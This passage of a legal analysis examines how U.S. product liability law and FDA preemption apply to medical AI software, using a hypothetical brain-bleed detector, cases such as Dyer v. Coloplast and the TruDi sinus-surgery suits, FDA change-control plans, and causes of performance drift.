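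Federal law comes closest to imposing such a duty in its rule on published research. The maker of an approved device must tell FDA about new studies of the device that it knows of "or reasonably should know of", so failing to read the journals is no defense. The rule does not require the maker to run its own study. FDA could require regular accuracy checks as a condition of approval, just as it could through special controls. The Second Circuit has suggested that a patient could sue over a breach of such a condition if state law allows the claim.

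*Wieder* suggests that claims over carelessly performed voluntary work may also survive. State law often requires someone who volunteers for a task to do it carefully. JD Supra's *Medical and Life Sciences* reports that, after a recall of unused implants, the child's own implant was at first judged to be working but later failed. McConnell (2025), another defense lawyer, reports that a claim of careless testing after the surgery survived the magistrate judge's review. The company had not argued that federal law preempted the claim, so the ruling doesn't settle whether such claims can survive preemption. If they can, a maker that offers to recheck its software after a scanner change and does it badly could be liable, while one that never offers could not.

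In some states, the maker of an approved device can be sued if it compares the device's flags with the final readings, discovers that patients are being hurt and hides it. If it reports the harm promptly, it is protected, although the report may lead to a recall and lost customers. A maker that never checks is also protected, and it avoids the expense of both the checking and a recall. The patient hurt by a *cleared* bleed detector would not need a parallel claim and could argue to the jury that a careful company would have checked.

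## Software updates and the defense that the maker could not change the device

The patient hurt by a cleared bleed detector can argue that a careful maker would have checked the software and fixed it. The maker may reply that it could not legally change the software without FDA's permission. This defense, called impossibility preemption, is a form of implied preemption. It defeats a state-law claim when the company could not have met its state duty without a federal agency's consent. Makers of cleared devices have the most reason to try it, since they usually cannot claim express preemption under *Lohr*.

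### Where the defense comes from

The Supreme Court developed the modern rule in three cases about prescription drugs, which, unlike devices, have no express preemption clause.

Diana Levine, the plaintiff in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. She said the label should have warned against the injection method the clinic used. FDA had approved the label, but its regulations let the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning first and get approval afterwards. Wyeth could therefore have obeyed both federal and state law, and the Supreme Court ruled for Levine 6 to 3. To win, Wyeth would have needed "clear evidence" that FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

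The Court reached a different result for generic drugs in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), because a generic drug's label must match the brand-name label. The makers could have asked FDA to strengthen both labels, but the Court held 5 to 4 that this did not defeat the defense, because the test was whether a company could "independently do under federal law what state law requires of it".

*Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) extended this defense to claims about a drug's design. Karen Bartlett took a generic painkiller and had a reaction that destroyed much of her skin. A jury found the drug unreasonably dangerous and awarded her $21 million, but federal law bars a generic maker from changing the drug's chemical composition or its label. The lower court had reasoned that the company could have stopped selling the drug. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, again 5 to 4, because a company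 can always avoid a conflict between state and federal law by leaving the market, so the defense would never succeed if that option counted.

A patient's rights can therefore depend on which changes the company could make without asking FDA.

### Coloplast's pelvic mesh

On July 2, 2026, a federal judge in Florida rejected the defense for a cleared device in *Dyer v. Coloplast Corp.* A surgeon had implanted Coloplast's mesh to treat the plaintiff's urinary incontinence. She developed pain in her pelvis, groin and leg, and had two more operations. Coloplast argued that it could not change the design on its own because a change would have required a new 510(k). The judge answered that the company had "complete and independent control" over the design before it sought clearance, so it could have designed a safer mesh in the first place. (Her warning claim survived too. The label listed the injuries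 she suffered, but her expert said it should also have compared the risks of two types of sling.)

Yeary objects that the judge considered the wrong point in time. State law generally asks whether a product was defective when it left the maker's hands. By then FDA had cleared this mesh, and Coloplast would have had to submit a different 510(k) to sell a different one. On this view, the plaintiff was in effect arguing that Coloplast should never have started selling the mesh, which is an argument *Bartlett* rules out. The judge's opinion does not address this objection.

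The objection has some force, because under *Mensing* the question is what a company can do without FDA's help. But it would bar every design claim over a cleared device, since all such devices needed FDA's permission before sale. In *Lohr*, all nine justices let such a claim proceed, though they considered only the express preemption clause. *Bartlett* also differs because federal law barred the company in that case from selling any other formula, whereas Coloplast could have submitted any design it liked. Yeary concedes that makers of cleared devices almost always lose these arguments.

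Software is a harder case than mesh because the maker can change it after sale. The judge's reasoning works for a fault that the maker could have avoided before clearance, such as training the bleed detector on too few of the scanners then in use. But if the hospital's new scanner came onto the market a year after clearance, the maker could not have trained the detector on its images before then. The patient could still argue that the maker should have built in an alarm for unfamiliar images. A claim that the maker should have retrained the model later depends on what it could do after clearance, which the judge in *Dyer* did not need to decide.

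Yeary's rule about the moment of sale also fits software badly. A maker supplies a mesh once, but a software company arguably supplies its product again with each update, and a company that runs the model on its own servers may never have handed it over. If courts counted each update as a new sale, a company would have to defend its latest version, so one that never updated would have to defend only the original.

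### Which changes need FDA's permission

Under 21 C.F.R. § 807.81(a)(3), as reproduced by FindLaw, the maker of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change in its intended use. The maker decides whether a change meets either test. If it decides that the change does not, it records its reasons and makes the change without a new 510(k).

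FDA issued guidance in October 2017 on when a software change requires a new 510(k). The main test is whether the change introduces or modifies a risk, or a measure for controlling a risk, that could lead to significant harm, as Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance on Changes Related to Cleared* (2017) explains. If the maker intends a change to significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the change will also likely need a new 510(k), according to WSGR's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Deciding When to Submit a 510(k)*. FDA said in its 2016 draft that a fix that only returns software to its cleared specifications most likely does not need one, according to RAPS's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on 510(k) Device Modifications*.

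The rule for approved devices, 21 C.F.R. § 814.39, is stricter, because a change can require approval even if its effect on safety or effectiveness is not significant. The maker asks for approval in a filing called a supplement. According to FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*, a minor software change can go through a quicker "real-time" review. A significant change in performance that needs substantial new clinical data gets a full review, sometimes with an outside panel.

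The exception is the rule on safety warnings that Dickson tried to use against Dexcom. It lets the maker of an approved device strengthen a warning before FDA approves the supplement, once FDA has acknowledged that the change qualifies. The maker needs newly acquired information and some evidence that the device caused the problem, according to FDAnews' *Final Rule Clarifies Device Labeling Changes*. In a 2008 Federal Register notice, FDA grouped this exception with the drug rule that had allowed Wyeth to change its label.

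The table applies these rules to three things the bleed detector's maker might have done, assuming FDA had authorized none of them in advance.

| Change | If FDA cleared the device | If FDA approved the device |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model on scans from new scanners | Probably a new 510(k) | A supplement, with FDA's approval first |
| Lowering the score at which the software flags a scan | Probably a new 510(k), because the software would miss fewer bleeds but raise more false alarms | A supplement, with FDA's approval first |
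| Warning hospitals to retest after changing a scanner | Probably no new 510(k), because the software and its intended use stay the same | A supplement, but the warning can take effect before approval |

Retraining after drift is the hardest of these cases to classify. FDA generally treats retraining to improve accuracy as a change that needs a submission. The maker could argue that it is only restoring the accuracy the software had when FDA cleared it, which sounds like a return to cleared specifications. But retraining produces a different model, which may do better on the new scanner and worse on the old ones.

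To win, the patient has to show that an update would have caught the bleed. But stronger evidence of that also makes it easier for the maker to argue that the update would have significantly affected safety and so needed a new 510(k). The maker can make the same argument about an alarm added after sale, because the alarm would be a new measure for controlling a serious risk.

For a cleared device, the warning claim is the least vulnerable to the impossibility defense. For an approved device, the exception for warnings defeats that defense much as it defeated Wyeth's, but it does not overcome express preemption, especially after *Durnell*.

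### Getting permission in advance

A maker can avoid filing a new submission for every update by asking FDA to authorize planned changes when it authorizes the device. FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, the maker of an approved or cleared device needs no further submission for a change that is consistent with the device's predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes are made.

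FDA published its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in December 2024. According to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025), it issued the current version on August 18, 2025.

The maker first lists the specific changes it plans to make, and FDA recommends keeping the list short. For the bleed detector, one change might be retraining the model to work with more CT scanners. The maker then writes a protocol for making and testing each change. The protocol covers where the new scans will come from, what will prompt retraining, how accurate the new version has to be, and how hospitals will receive the update and learn what is different. The maker also assesses what could go wrong, such as a loss of accuracy on older scanners, and how the testing would catch it. FDA reviews the plan along with the device and names the plan, by title and version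 number, in the authorization letter.

After that, the maker can retrain the model, run the tests and, if the new version passes, release it without asking FDA. The maker updates the label and records the change.

FDA's hypothetical examples show how closely the maker has to follow the plan. One company's plan lets it extend its skin-lesion software to phones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. It can add two such phones, but adding a thermal camera requires a new submission because the plan does not mention thermal cameras. Another company retrains its ventilator software as planned but also needs a new submission, because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

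A significant change outside the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seize it or go to court. But FDA does not treat a maker that never uses the plan as departing from it, so the plan allows software updates without requiring them.

Most AI devices still come without such a plan. Of the 86 that FDA authorized in the second quarter of 2026, 12 had records that referred to a plan, according to Innolitics. One of the 12 was Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity, which outlines and measures possible bleeding on head CT scans, so a plan for the bleed detector is realistic. Aidoc's triage software for blocked brain arteries works more like the bleed detector, but FDA cleared it in May 2026 without a plan.

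### How a plan affects preemption

A plan weakens the impossibility defense considerably. The maker has to show that it could not act independently, but if its plan covers new scanners, it already had the permission it claims it lacked. It could still argue that a retrained model might have failed the plan's tests. Nobody ever trained that model, so the patient would have trouble answering this argument without an expert and the maker's data.

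A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a maker not to ask for a plan. For most companies that would be bad advice, since the defense rarely works for cleared devices and a plan can save months of review on every update. Forgoing a plan might not even preserve the defense, because on the reasoning in *Dyer*, the maker had full control before clearance over whether to request one. The maker would cite *Mensing* in response, where the drug companies could also have asked FDA for help and the Court held that this made no difference.

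For an approved device, a plan may well strengthen the maker's position. FDA's regulations forbid selling such a device in a way that is "inconsistent with any conditions to approval" in FDA's order, according to the eCFR's *Subpart E—Postapproval Requirements*. If the order makes the plan a condition, its tests, accuracy targets and label updates become federal requirements for that device. A patient who says the maker should have tested on more scanners than the plan called for is seeking to add to those requirements, so *Riegel* bars the claim. A claim that the maker should have retrained sooner probably fails too, because the plan allowed an earlier update without requiring it. The maker would therefore win on express preemption even though it would lose the impossibility defense.

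Defense lawyers could try the same argument for cleared devices. FDA regards an authorized plan as a "technological characteristic" of the device, and the plan binds the maker in far more detail than the clearance in *Lohr* did. A court could reasonably find that a plan's test criteria are requirements specific to the device. Holding that the plan bars claims about problems it never mentions would be a much bigger step. No court seems to have decided either point. If FDA authorizes a plan through De Novo, it expects to write special controls, which may include requirements for the plan and would also apply to later competitors.

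Plans could also give patients grounds to sue. FDA may include performance requirements for updates and require the maker to give notice if the device "does not function as intended". If FDA required notice to hospitals and the maker failed to give it, the maker would violate a federal requirement that closely matches the ordinary state duty to warn. That would avoid the problem in *Conklin*, where the maker's federal duty was to report to FDA and its state duty was to warn doctors. The statute does not specify who must receive the notice, so FDA would have to name hospitals in the plan.

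### Whether changing software escapes preemption

Tschider (2021), in *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that patients may be able to avoid preemption. AI models are opaque and they change, so it is nearly impossible to predict every hazard a faulty one might create. Courts have justified preemption by the thoroughness of FDA's review, and that justification weakens if FDA could not have reviewed what a product later became. Tschider also suggests that it may matter whether FDA reviewed the software separately from the rest of the device.

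Lawyers had been arguing about this since FDA first proposed change plans in 2019. A plaintiffs' lawyer told Bloomberg Law that there was "a gray area as to what would be preempted". John Sullivan, who defends manufacturers, called preemption an "open question" if an algorithm changed beyond what FDA had approved.

Bexis replied that there was no gray area. As long as FDA reviews a device through a PMA and the Supreme Court follows *Riegel*, the maker is protected, whatever the technology. A patient cannot ask a jury to find that FDA should have looked harder or demanded a new application, because courts leave those decisions to the agency. Bexis also compared a changing algorithm to off-label use, where a doctor uses an approved device for an unapproved purpose. Most courts find preemption in those cases, reasoning that FDA approves devices, not uses. Bexis acknowledged that a wholly new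 kind of FDA review would reopen the question, and that a cleared device would get only the protection that clearance provides.

Bexis has the better argument about changes within a plan, and the 2022 statute strengthens it. Under that statute, such changes need no further approval, so the updated version is as lawful as the original. Nathan Brown, an FDA lawyer, described the idea well in 2019, when he told Bloomberg Law that FDA would be approving a device's methodology as much as the device itself.

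The comparison with off-label use is less convincing. A doctor who puts a catheter in the wrong artery is still using the catheter FDA approved, but a model that has changed beyond its plan is no longer the approved model. If the change affects safety, the maker has broken the rule on supplements, which would allow a parallel claim.

Tschider's argument also applies to few products. It matters mainly for the small number of approved AI devices, because patients with cleared ones seldom need a way around preemption. It fits best with "adaptive" software, which keeps learning while doctors use it. Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, explains that such software is harder to regulate because its outputs may differ from those regulators expected when they allowed it onto the market. But in late 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorized any adaptive AI device, according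 to Healthcare Dive. The argument doesn't help the patient in the running example either, because the bleed detector itself never changed.

### Whether the maker could have retrained the bleed detector in time

Suppose FDA had cleared the bleed detector without a plan. The maker would have needed scans from the new scanner with confirmed readings, and time to retrain and test the model. Then it would probably have had to file a new 510(k). At the median review times for the second quarter of 2026, FDA's review would have added about a month if the change qualified for the short "Special" form, and nearly six months if it did not. The maker could probably have finished if the hospital changed its scanner a year before the missed bleed, but could not have finished if the change came only a few weeks before.

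Having enough time to change the software would not defeat the impossibility defense, because the maker would still have needed FDA's consent. The patient would do better to argue that the maker should have designed the software differently before clearance, as the plaintiff argued in *Dyer*, or that it should have warned hospitals. The maker could probably have sent hospitals a letter within days, telling them to retest the software on any new scanner before relying on it.

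With a plan that covered new scanners, the maker could lawfully have released a retrained model as soon as it passed the tests. FDA's guidance gives new makes and models of imaging equipment as an example of a suitable change, so a maker that left them out of its plan could hardly claim that the problem was unforeseen. If FDA had *approved* the detector with such a plan, the maker would have been just as free to retrain it, but the patient would probably have no claim.

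The maker did not know that the software was missing more bleeds, though all of this assumes that it did. In its guidance, FDA suggests that makers consider whether they have a plan to monitor the device in real use "and, if not, why is it not necessary?" Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, reads the August 2025 version as calling for monitoring that can detect drift, with set triggers and a way to return to an earlier version of the software. These recommendations are not binding. A maker with a plan for software changes but no monitoring could lawfully have retrained the bleed detector at any time, but would have seen no reason to.

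## Obstacles to injury claims other than preemption

The preemption defense will usually fail against the patient hurt by the cleared bleed detector, but the patient still has to win an ordinary injury suit. State law poses other obstacles, some of which are harder to overcome with software than with an implant.

### Whom the maker has to warn

In most states, the maker of a prescription drug, or of a device that patients get through a doctor, meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor. This is the learned intermediary rule, which the Arizona Supreme Court relied on in *Conklin*. The doctor knows the patient and can judge which risks matter. The Texas Supreme Court applied the rule to drugs in *Centocor v. Hamilton* in 2012. Patricia Hamilton had developed a lupus-like illness while taking a drug for Crohn's disease, and a video that her clinic showed her did not mention that risk. She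 lost because the company had warned her doctors, who already knew about the risk.

It makes sense for the maker of triage software to warn medical professionals rather than patients, because a patient with a suspected brain bleed has no use for the warning. The rule is a bigger obstacle when the patient tries to prove causation, which requires showing that a better warning would have changed what the professional did. If the radiologist testifies that everyone in the department already knew a new scanner could disrupt the software, the warning claim probably fails.

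It is also unclear who the intermediary is. The advice to retest after changing a scanner would help whoever runs the hospital's imaging equipment much more than the radiologist on duty. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it as well as the surgeon who used it. The court ordered a new trial because the jury had not been told about the duty to the hospital. That reasoning applies well to the bleed detector, but the decision rests on Washington's product liability statute, and a court elsewhere could hold that a warning to the radiologists was enough.

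### Whether software is a product

Strict liability applies to products, while a service provider is normally liable only if it was careless. Courts have long hesitated to call software a product because it is intangible and often resembles advice.

In a chapter of *AI and Data as Medical Devices* (Cohen, Minssen and colleagues, 2022), Barbara Evans and Frank Pasquale argue that FDA has largely settled whether medical software is a product or a service. Congress gave FDA power over products such as drugs and devices, and left medical services to the states. A state judge who called FDA-regulated software a service would therefore imply that the agency had exceeded its authority, which few judges would want to do.

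The argument is persuasive but not binding. A judge could accept that software is a "device" under the federal statute and still find that it isn't a "product" under a state liability law written for physical goods. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the federal appeals court for New Jersey ruled that an algorithm that scores defendants for bail hearings was not a product. But that algorithm was a government tool not sold commercially, so the case is a weak precedent for a company that licenses software to hospitals.

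More recent rulings have tended to look at what a particular part of the software does. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) describes a California judge who compared individual functions of social media platforms with physical products and let claims proceed over missing parental and screen-time controls. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The bleed detector should qualify as a product under that approach, since it works much like an alarm. Few people would doubt that the same model was part of a product if a manufacturer built it into a CT scanner.

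The dispute over whether AI is a product may also matter less than the volume of writing about it suggests. A patient who loses on this point can usually still sue for negligence, which differs little from strict liability in most design claims. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, reports that complaints about AI now focus on how companies built and tested their systems and which safeguards they left out, whether or not AI formally counts as a product.

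### Showing that a better design was possible

For a complicated product, courts generally expect the patient to identify a reasonable alternative design. Texas requires this by statute. The alternative must have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control, and it must be one that would have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness.

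Evans and Pasquale think training data is a promising target for injury claims. They treat the choice of data as a central design decision, so software trained on too few patients, or on the wrong ones, is defective by design. An alternative design always seems to exist, namely the same software trained on more representative data. Earlier suits over faulty information failed because courts were reluctant to call information itself a product. This kind of claim avoids that problem by treating the software as the product and the data as one of its design features.

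They see a particular need for such claims where software does better than doctors for most patients but worse for groups that were rare in the training data. If the legal standard of care is what an unaided doctor would have done, a patient from one of those groups may have no negligence claim even though the maker could have foreseen the error.

The patient would find it harder to show that the alternative was *reasonable*. The jury would have to weigh the cost and delay of getting more data, and whether the maker could have obtained it. Hospitals control their scans, and a small company may not have been able to buy images from every scanner model. The patient also needs evidence that the better-trained version would have caught this particular bleed. In a pacemaker case, an expert can examine the broken lead. Here, an expert could try to retrain the model and run it on the patient's scan,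 but that requires the maker's code and data, a lot of money and a judge willing to order disclosure.

Evans and Pasquale's other proposal concerns software whose output nobody can explain. Suppose a developer avoids FDA oversight through the exemption for decision support software by saying that it built its product to let doctors review the basis for each recommendation. After an injury, the patient's lawyer asks the doctor on the witness stand how the software reached its recommendation. They argue that if the doctor cannot answer, the software departs from its intended design and so has a manufacturing defect, whether or not the developer was careless.

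This theory is clever, but it targets developers that have avoided FDA regulation, and the best reason offered for calling software a product is that FDA regulates it. Those developers will say they provide a service. The doctor's silence might also show only that the doctor never learned to use the software. The patient would still have to prove that an explanation would have led to different treatment. The theory would not help against the maker of the bleed detector, because that company never claimed the exemption.

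### Proving cause when a clinician also read the scan

The bleed detector only changes the order in which the radiologist reads scans. To establish that the missed flag caused the disability, the patient has to prove that properly designed software would have flagged the scan, that the radiologist would then have opened it in time, and that earlier treatment would have prevented the harm.

Courts ask whether causation is more likely than not. If the first two links are each 80 percent likely and the third is 70 percent likely once the others hold, the chance that all three hold is only about 45 percent. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but defense lawyers can challenge each link separately. The last may be the weakest, since many people with brain bleeds do badly even with prompt treatment. Some states, including Massachusetts, let patients recover from a negligent doctor for a lost chance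 of a better outcome. Texas rejected this in 1993, and it isn't clear that states that accept it for malpractice would extend it to product makers.

The maker can also argue that its software left the patient no worse off, because the scan would have waited in the same queue without it. But courts in design-defect cases usually compare the product with a safer version of it, not with its absence. The hospital may also have stopped checking the queue in other ways once it had the software.

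Suppose the radiologist did open the scan promptly, saw no flag and overlooked a small bleed. The maker will argue that the radiologist was responsible for reading the scan independently. The patient will answer that people relax when a machine has already checked their work (automation bias). A jury can believe both and divide the fault. In Texas, a defendant found 50 percent responsible or less generally pays only its own share, so the maker owes much less if the jury puts most of the blame on the radiologist.

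The patient's claim against the radiologist could fail too. According to ACSH, a science advocacy group, the law requires proof that the doctor acted unreasonably in following the software or departing from it. A radiologist who trusted a widely used product that had worked for two years may well have acted reasonably. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, describes a study in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who should answer for 12 missed cases.

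A clinician's involvement doesn't always defeat a claim against the software company. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), the federal appeals court that covers Virginia revived a suit over hospital ordering software. A doctor had used it to order continuous monitoring of a patient's oxygen level after surgery, and the software allegedly scheduled the first check for the next morning. The patient suffered permanent brain damage. Jurors can easily understand a wrong time on an order, but a claim is much harder to explain to them when the alleged error is that a model scored a patient's scan slightly below its threshold.

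### What clearance is worth short of preemption

A maker that cannot use FDA clearance to block a claim may still want to tell the jury that its product was cleared. Courts disagree sharply about whether to allow this, as two cases against Bard show.

In Donna Cisson's suit over Bard's pelvic mesh, trial judge Joseph Goodwin excluded evidence of the mesh's 510(k) clearance, and the jury awarded her $2 million in 2013. The appeals court upheld the exclusion in 2016. It reasoned that clearance is mainly about equivalence to an older product and says little about safety, and that explaining this to jurors would have required a trial within the trial. In Booker's case over the blood clot filter, the Arizona judge allowed evidence of the clearance. Georgia law governed both women's claims. Cisson won on design and Booker did not, but the products and the evidence differed too much to attribute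 the different outcomes to whether the jury heard about clearance.

Goodwin's approach seems better suited to a 1980s pacemaker lead than to AI software with many accuracy tests on file. But a maker can show jurors those tests without the clearance by calling the people who ran them, and the patient's lawyer can ask which scanners they used. The clearance adds FDA's reputation, and jurors could easily mistake a finding of equivalence for a finding of safety.

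Some states go further and presume that a maker is not liable if it met federal standards. Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code § 82.008 contains two such presumptions, which cover claims about a product's design or label but not manufacturing defects. One applies if the product complied with mandatory federal safety standards that governed the risk in question. The other applies if a federal agency approved or licensed the product before sale "after full consideration of the product's risks and benefits". The patient can overcome either presumption by proving that the federal standards or procedures were inadequate to protect the public, or that the maker withheld or misrepresented relevant information.

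A 510(k) clearance fits the second presumption poorly because it is not an approval. In *Lewis v. Johnson & Johnson*, a 2014 mesh case under Texas law, Judge Goodwin held that clearance did not entitle the maker to either presumption. His ruling doesn't bind Texas courts, since he was a federal judge in West Virginia predicting what they would do. Premarket approval fits the text easily, but the maker of an approved device can already invoke preemption under *Riegel* and seldom needs a presumption.

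The first presumption could matter more for AI. FDA's special controls for triage software are mandatory, and they require labels to warn of situations in which the software may fail. A maker that complied could argue that a federal standard governed the risk that hurt the patient. The mesh cases don't settle that argument because they were about the clearance process, not detailed controls for one type of software. The patient could reply that the controls were inadequate because they didn't require accuracy checks after sale.

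Proving that the maker misled FDA may be a less useful reply. In *Lofton v. McNeil* (2012), the Fifth Circuit held that *Buckman* bars patients from using a similar exception in Texas's drug statute unless FDA itself has found fraud. Courts could easily rule the same way on devices.

### Contracts that shift the cost to hospitals

Even when a patient wins, the maker may not bear the cost. Hospitals license software under contracts that can cap what the maker owes them or require them to indemnify the maker, which means reimbursing it for damages and legal fees. The patient didn't sign the contract and can still sue the maker, but if a jury orders the maker to pay $5 million and the hospital has agreed to indemnify it, the hospital or its insurer may pay instead. Some states limit such promises. Texas courts, for instance, enforce a promise to cover another party's own negligence only if the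 contract says so expressly.

Evans and Pasquale say developers commonly use such terms, but they give no figure. Their examples come from contracts for electronic health records, some of which also had gag clauses that kept hospitals from publicly discussing safety problems. The hospital may have the best evidence that the developer was careless, but its license can bar it from suing on that ground. Companies that deal directly with patients can also use contracts to keep disputes out of court, as Dexcom did with its arbitration clause.

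Thomason and colleagues favor preempting state rules on medical AI, but they too write that limited indemnity "sharply" skews legal risk toward doctors and hospitals. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) advises hospitals to negotiate these terms carefully. A large hospital chain may be able to do so, but a small rural hospital probably has to accept the standard contract. For the bleed detector, there is a case for a cost-shifting clause, because the hospital knew it had replaced its scanner and the maker did not. The clause would be harder to defend if the maker had never told the hospital that changing scanners mattered.

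### How few AI cases there are

Courts have rarely, if ever, applied most of these rules to AI. Mello and Guha searched for guidance in more than 800 tort cases about AI and conventional software, inside and outside health care, according to Stanford's medical blog Scope. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) calls the case law "sparse". Mello and Guha analyzed 51 cases of physical injury, but not all of them involved clinical AI. Some concerned conventional software or injuries unrelated to medicine.

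The count leaves out cases that settled or ended without a written decision, so it doesn't show how often software hurts patients. But it does mean that lawyers have to argue by analogy with cases about mesh, robots and hospital ordering systems. In 2026, HLC's law firm outlook *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* found that there was still no clear framework for claims against AI developers. Mondaq's *AI Litigation Update* reports that, until recently, lawsuits over AI in health care were mostly about insurers refusing coverage. A dispute over sinus surgery in Texas was one of the first signs of a change.

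### The TruDi sinus-surgery cases

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, gives the fullest account of what followed.

Before the change, TruDi had been on the market for about three years, with seven reported malfunctions and one reported injury. Afterwards, FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked through one patient's nose. In another case, the surgeon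 punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, and both sued.

Erin Ralph had surgery in Fort Worth in June 2022 to widen a blocked sinus. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, Marc Dean, and that an injured artery formed a clot. She spent five days in intensive care, and surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. More than a year later she still had trouble walking without a brace. In May 2023 Dean was using TruDi on another patient, Donna Fernihough, when one of her arteries allegedly "blew", and she had a stroke the same day.

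Fernihough's complaint makes the more detailed accusations. It alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", that Dean warned the company of unresolved problems, and that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps the supporting documents sealed. Acclarent paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024.

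Acclarent denies the claims in both suits. It says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. That could matter a great deal in Texas, where a seller that didn't make a product is generally not liable for it unless an exception applies, such as having helped design it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" linking it or its AI to any injury.

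Integra is right that the reports cannot prove cause. FDA warns that several reports may describe the same incident. The rise is striking, but as with the glucose monitors, the count means little without the number of users, and surgeons may have used TruDi far more after 2021. Publicity about AI could also have made people quicker to report. Reviewing such reports can greatly change the count. FDA received at least 16 reports that the AI in Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the AI had missed only one event, though this is the company's own assessment.

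Ralph and Fernihough could argue that TruDi was defective, but to prove that the AI was at fault they would need evidence from inside the software. Acclarent said the machine learning identified parts of the anatomy and calculated the shortest route between two points. Most of the injury reports, however, are about the system showing instruments in the wrong place, which could be a fault in ordinary tracking.

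Ralph tried to get some of that evidence before suing. She wanted to question the company under oath to learn whether Dean, TruDi or the specialist who monitored her nerves during surgery was to blame. Her lawyer said that Dean's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery" and that the monitoring seemed to have worked properly. The lawyer also feared that Acclarent would move the case to federal court and immediately raise preemption. That fear was probably exaggerated, since navigation systems of this kind normally reach the market through 510(k), but it shows that a preemption defense can worry a plaintiff even where it is weak.

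A trial judge granted the request, but an appeals court reversed the order on June 7, 2024, two weeks before Ralph's deadline to sue. Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, wrote that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of questioning the company early outweighed the burden. Ralph's lawyer had already told the court about complaints from surgeons and a voluntary recall. Ralph later sued in state court in Dallas, and Fernihough sued in federal court in Fort Worth.

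Both suits were still pending when Reuters published its investigation. On February 11, 2026, Mealey's' *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Fort Worth had urged the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgery to resolve a dispute over evidence themselves. The notice doesn't name the parties, but the court and the claims match those in Fernihough's suit. In its report for the quarter ending in June 2026, Integra LifeSciences (2026) describes several lawsuits but doesn't mention TruDi. The company says its legal matters are either covered by insurance or indemnity or unlikely to do it material financial harm.

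## How performance drift is detected and who has to look for it

Everyone involved in the TruDi operations soon knew that something had gone wrong, but a hospital may not notice for months that its diagnostic software has drifted, because the software still runs, flags some scans and never shows an error message. The only way to find the decline is to compare the software's results or input data with something else.

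### How accuracy changes when the software doesn't

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists causes of drift including changes in clinical practice, patients, incoming data and hospital equipment. FDA treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because a check that detects one can miss another.

In the running example, the inputs changed, but this can happen without a new scanner. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* also lists new scanning protocols and new ways of reconstructing an image from the raw signal as causes, and a technician can change either in an afternoon.

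A disease can also become more or less common among the patients whom the hospital scans. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, tested a bleed detector on 2,960 head CTs at a German university hospital, and 10.5 percent of the scans showed a bleed. At that rate, if a detector catches 90 percent of bleeds and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other scans, about two-thirds of its flags will be right. If the emergency department then starts scanning every older patient who has had a fall, and the share of scans with a bleed drops to 1 percent, fewer than one flag in six will be right. The software still distinguishes scans with a bleed from those without one as well as before, but radiologists may well stop hurrying when it flags a scan.

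The hardest change to spot is in the link between the image and the diagnosis. In 2019, hazy patches in both lungs had many possible causes, and no software could have suggested COVID-19. By April 2020, the same patches often meant COVID-19. A new definition can have the same effect. If doctors redefine sepsis, a model trained on the old definition will keep predicting something they no longer call sepsis.

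Published measurements of one model's accuracy over time seem to be rare. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes one, for software that diagnosed COVID-19. For 19 weeks after a hospital began using the software, researchers measured its AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The software averaged about 0.70, but it ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 when the researchers divided the period into quarters.

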